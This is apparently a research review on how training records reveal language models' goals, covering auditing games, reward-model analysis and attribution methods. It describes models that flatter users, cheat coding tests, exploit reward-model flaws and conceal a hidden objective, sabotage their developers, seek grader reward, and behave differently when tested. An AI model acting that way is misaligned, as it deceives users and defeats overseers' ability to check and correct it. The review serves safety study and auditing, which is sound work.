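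McCoy and colleagues call this a "teleological approach" and cite Lombrozo and Carey. They compare it to explaining why Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. This kind of explanation bases the purpose on the known history, so it can predict failures that a good fit between behavior and goal would hide.

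These predictions are about accuracy rather than goals. GPT-4 may just have been bad at the rarer cipher, so its mistakes are not clear cases of goal misgeneralization. The analysis also left out any training after pre-training. A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. It did much better on rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters.

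The old pattern was weaker but still there. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also did far more hidden reasoning to form the unusual acronyms, although it got nearly all of them right. McCoy and colleagues conclude that an analysis of this kind must account for every type of training a system has had. Brown and Young's work on maze agents supports this conclusion, since predictions that ignored the agents' first stage of training were much worse.

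### What raters rewarded

When InstructGPT explained how to steal from a grocery store, Shah and colleagues couldn't tell whether its goal had misgeneralized or its raters had preferred such answers. Researchers can now study such questions directly if they have the ratings. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyzed seven datasets in which people chose between two answers.

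Their method converts both answers to lists of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses such numbers as a few active features, then finds 32 ways in which paired answers in the dataset tend to differ. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimate how much a feature affects the choice:

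*P*(rater chooses A) = *σ*(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*)

Here *z* measures how much more of the feature there is in answer A than in answer B, *ℓ* is the difference in length, and *σ* converts the total into a probability. The number *β* shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice after allowing for length.

Human preferences differed considerably between datasets. In LMArena, where members of the public compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were for harmful material. In a dataset called HH-RLHF, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance by 14 points. Someone who knew only that a model had been trained on human preferences could not tell whether the training had favored complying with harmful requests or refusing them.

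Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, the choices can't show which values the raters prefer. A pair whose answers differ in some respect can give a little evidence about what raters prefer in that respect, and researchers can look for such pairs before anyone rates them.

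Even a clear preference can have more than one explanation. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Raters don't seem to have been hostile to the environment, since 75% of them described themselves as center or left-leaning. "Avoid irrelevant material" and "avoid sustainability" fit these choices about equally well, and a model that learned the second could give worse answers to someone who asks about sustainability.

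Movva and colleagues tested whether a preference they had found affects training by reversing the choices in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where people had favored an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original choices picked the best answer in 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model trained after the reversals scored 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere. This is good evidence that those choices shaped the reward model, though a chatbot trained with it might change by a different amount.

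The features achieve 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, so a developer who read every description would still miss some of what a model can learn from the ratings.

### Two habits that OpenAI traced to rewards

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Before the launch, the model had done well in most tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

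OpenAI later looked for the cause in the training. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The trial with users could hardly have revealed the problem because it also measured what users liked, so a model would be expected to do well whether its goal was to help users or to please them.

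This looks more like specification gaming than goal misgeneralization, because the new signal rewarded some of the unwanted behavior. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that fresher data and changes to memory may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

A year later, OpenAI traced an odder habit in more detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and rose further with later models. The habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

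The goblins may have come from the training reward as well as from the prompt for this personality, which asked for playful language. When OpenAI compared responses to the same training problems, it found that the reward for sounding nerdy also tended to favor responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins, though no one had intended this. The pattern appeared in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

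The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. An observer who read the reward rule might not have expected this. OpenAI suggests that the habit carried over from the rewarded setting and then spread further when the company reused the model's responses as training examples. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples of "goblin" and "gremlin".

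OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Its account doesn't include results from a model trained entirely after those changes, which would test the explanation most directly. Frequent mention of goblins is also a habit of style and hardly a goal, but the case shows that a reward can affect behavior well outside the setting where it applied.

### Auditors who looked for a planted objective

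It is hard to check whether a training record helps to find an ordinary language model's goals, because nobody knows for certain what those goals are. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting an objective in a model and asking other teams to discover it. In their paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective across many settings, including settings that were not in its training. This is close to the behavioral sense of "goal" that Shah and colleagues use.

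The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and papers that described these flaws as real. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and left the other five out of this training. They also trained it not to disclose what it was doing.

Training encouraged the model to exploit 47 flaws in reward models, but it also began to exploit the other five, which no reward or example had encouraged. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits should have ignored those five. The model also exploited new flaws that it read about in a news article while answering an unrelated question. It did so more when the article attributed the preferences to reward models than when it attributed them to other groups, such as mathematicians. These results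 favor describing the model's goal as "do whatever reward models score highly" rather than "do the 47 things that earned reward".

Models given the later training without the made-up documents showed much less of this behavior. The documents supplied the knowledge that connected the rewarded habits, so the list of rewards alone would not have been enough to predict how the model would generalize.

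Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three received its weights and a large sample of its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. The table shows how long each team worked before finding the documents about reward models.

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
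| 1 | Weights and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Messages only | 14+ | 70+ | No |

The made-up documents were only one in 10,000 of the roughly 4.5 million texts in the pre-training sample, too rare to find by reading at random. Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviors, saw which internal features became active, and found one connected with flaws in reward models. Team 2 cataloged some of the model's odd behavior and then used internal features too. Team 3 got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team keywords to search for. It reached the documents slightly sooner, however, by searching for a character's name that the researchers' text generator happened to overuse.

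Team 3 never used the weights, so the training data was the main difference between its access and Team 4's. But the teams also differed in size and background, and Team 4's members were from outside Anthropic. Four teams are too few to measure how much the data helped.

Team 4 noticed strange habits but could not rule out that the developers had trained each one directly. The fine-tuning data would have been evidence against this, because it contained no demonstrations of some of the habits, such as ending a poem with lines about the poem itself. That habit was one of the five flaws that the researchers had left out of the rewards.

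Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their game may have been too easy for anyone with the data, since the documents stated the crucial information outright. A goal that arose from many small influences would leave no such document. Search also worked best when the auditors already had some idea of what to look for.

Some of the same researchers have since tested audits that don't use training data. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test in which an auditor examined five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic's work openly. The auditor, a person working with an automated system, classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated system alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating conversations with the other two, but its summaries and averages of about 2,100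 conversations obscured them. Behavior can therefore be enough to find an unconcealed problem, as long as someone reads the right examples.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An automated investigator talked to each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. The investigator was right in 35.5% of its attempts with conversation alone, and in 58.0% when it also had a tool that used a second model to write many opening passages for the tested model to continue.

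Success depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The same tool achieved over 80% on models that had learned from documents describing the behavior, but helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Finding nothing in an audit is therefore weaker evidence when the developers trained the model on example conversations, and an auditor needs the training record to know whether they did.

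### When a plain reading of the record misleads

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, reports a case in which training made a model cheat more, even though every answer in the training set was correct and none of them cheated.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave a language model coding problems with a prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing code that made a particular test pass without properly solving the problem. They discarded the answers that cheated and trained models on the rest, with the encouraging prompt removed. The final dataset had 146 examples, few enough for one researcher to check many by hand and remove two or three hidden cheats. Even so, GPT-4o cheated more after this training.

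The reasoning before the answers likely explains this. About half of the examples mentioned a test case, 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% contained a remark that one of the tests was wrong. Training therefore strengthened the habits of thinking about the tests and answering honestly. This fits how policy updates work, since they can reinforce whatever led to a rewarded action.

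The result depends on the model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which cheated a lot initially, cheated less after the same training, but still more than after the standard training that the researchers used for comparison. Readers of the post suggested testing the explanation directly by training on the answers without the reasoning, and the researchers agreed that this would be valuable. One reader pointed out that an update favors the easiest way to produce the same words again, which may not be the computation that produced them the first time.

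Changing the instruction can also make bad examples less harmful. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on such code with an instruction that called them malicious and evil rarely showed this wider bad behavior by default. But a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought it back, and even prompts about writing code did so to some degree. The models had still learned the behavior, but whether they showed it depended on the context.

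The two results are consistent if training mainly teaches a model what the prompt doesn't already lead it to expect. In the two-cue example, each update was proportional to 1 − *P*, so a response that was already likely changed the weights very little. An instruction to be evil makes insecure code less surprising, which may leave less for the model to learn about its default behavior. Removing a prompt that encouraged cheating makes thoughts about the tests more surprising, so the weights change more. This is only a plausible account, but it shows why an observer needs to see the prompts as well as the responses, including any prompt the developers later removed.

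Sometimes even reading all of the training data doesn't reveal what a model will learn from it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests this effect. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student may say that it loves cats.

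Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. It appeared with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, but only when the addition was neither too small nor too large. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. With a teacher model that favored wolves, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its responses when the prompt matched the one from its training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. An untrained model named wolves in 8.9% of its responses.

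These findings make it less likely that odd preferences routinely spread through unrelated data, but they come from small open models and don't settle what happens in commercial systems. An auditor couldn't find the preference for wolves by reading the numbers, but a record of where the numbers came from, including the teacher's instruction, would give a reason to test for it.

### Tracing behavior back to training examples

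Reading and searching are not the only ways to connect behavior with training data. Methods of training-data attribution estimate how much each example contributed to something a model does. The classic approach uses influence functions, which ask how the trained model would have changed if one example had counted slightly more. If *f* is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, the influence of example *x* is approximately

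*I*(*x*) = −∇*f*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*x*)

The gradient ∇*L*(*x*) is the direction of weight change that increases the model's error on *x*. The matrix *H* describes how the gradient of the total training error changes as the weights move, and ∇*f* describes how the answer's probability depends on the weights. A positive result means that giving *x* more weight in training would have made the answer more likely.

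For a large language model, *H* is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. Other methods compare the gradients of training examples with those of the model's answers at several saved checkpoints. Researchers can also train many models on different subsets of the data and see how their behavior varies, which is the most direct approach but takes a lot of computation.

Attribution can suggest which documents to read when an auditor doesn't know what to search for. It could also show that one stage of training influenced an answer more than another did. But it only explains behavior that someone has already chosen to examine, and a high influence score doesn't show which feature of a training example mattered. If attribution picked out the lists of numbers that made a student model prefer wolves, a person reading those lists still wouldn't see why they had that effect.

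Missing examples are a more serious problem, because a method that ranks the existing examples cannot identify them. The two-cue agent ignores a coin on the left because no training level had one there. Attribution would credit all of the levels for the agent's tendency to go right, and none would stand out.

Repeating training with one part changed gives stronger evidence about a suspected cause. Movva and colleagues reversed people's choices, and Marks and colleagues left out the made-up documents. Each experiment showed the effect of a whole group of examples, which is often what an auditor wants to know, but the researchers had to suspect that group first.

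### Does the model care what its grader rewards?

Even a complete training record may not show whether a model's goal is to do what its designers intended or to do whatever the grader rewards, because both goals can fit its behavior equally well throughout reinforcement learning. In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared this problem to CoinRun and devised a way to distinguish the two goals. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they trained two copies of the same model, each on one of two sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader prefers a certain style of code and the developer prefers another. In the other set, these preferences are reversed.

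If *f* is one of the styles, the researchers measure

grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the developer prefers it

A large positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. Comparing the two copies helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely made one style more familiar.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the model's preferences between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, changed much less. In a test where the model had to break a promise to complete a task, the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

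To check the method, the team tried it on models with known tendencies. An open model that another group had trained to exploit flawed rewards had an average gap of 86 percentage points on one style of code, compared with 33 for the original model. That supports the measurement, though the additional documents might change how a model reasons about graders. The o3 results come from unfinished checkpoints, so they don't show how strongly any released model seeks reward. Testing for the trend required the saved checkpoints, because a list of tasks and scores could not have revealed it.

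### What outsiders can see

Most of this evidence is available only to the companies that train the models. Users noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, but only OpenAI could compare the rewards for responses with and without them. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1, they could see how many tokens of hidden reasoning it used but not the reasoning itself. They also had to assume that its training included a large amount of next-word prediction, because OpenAI hadn't documented this. Nief and colleagues studied open models partly because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

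Outsiders can do more when researchers publish their data. Movva and colleagues used existing preference datasets, though a company's own ratings may be quite different. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model like the one in Anthropic's auditing game, along with its training datasets (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Anyone can use these to practice an audit with the access that Team 4 lacked.

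For commercial models, outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to reveal. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most AI risk management efforts remain voluntary. They also warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behavior in a test less informative. This affects outside auditors most, because they usually have little besides tests to rely on.
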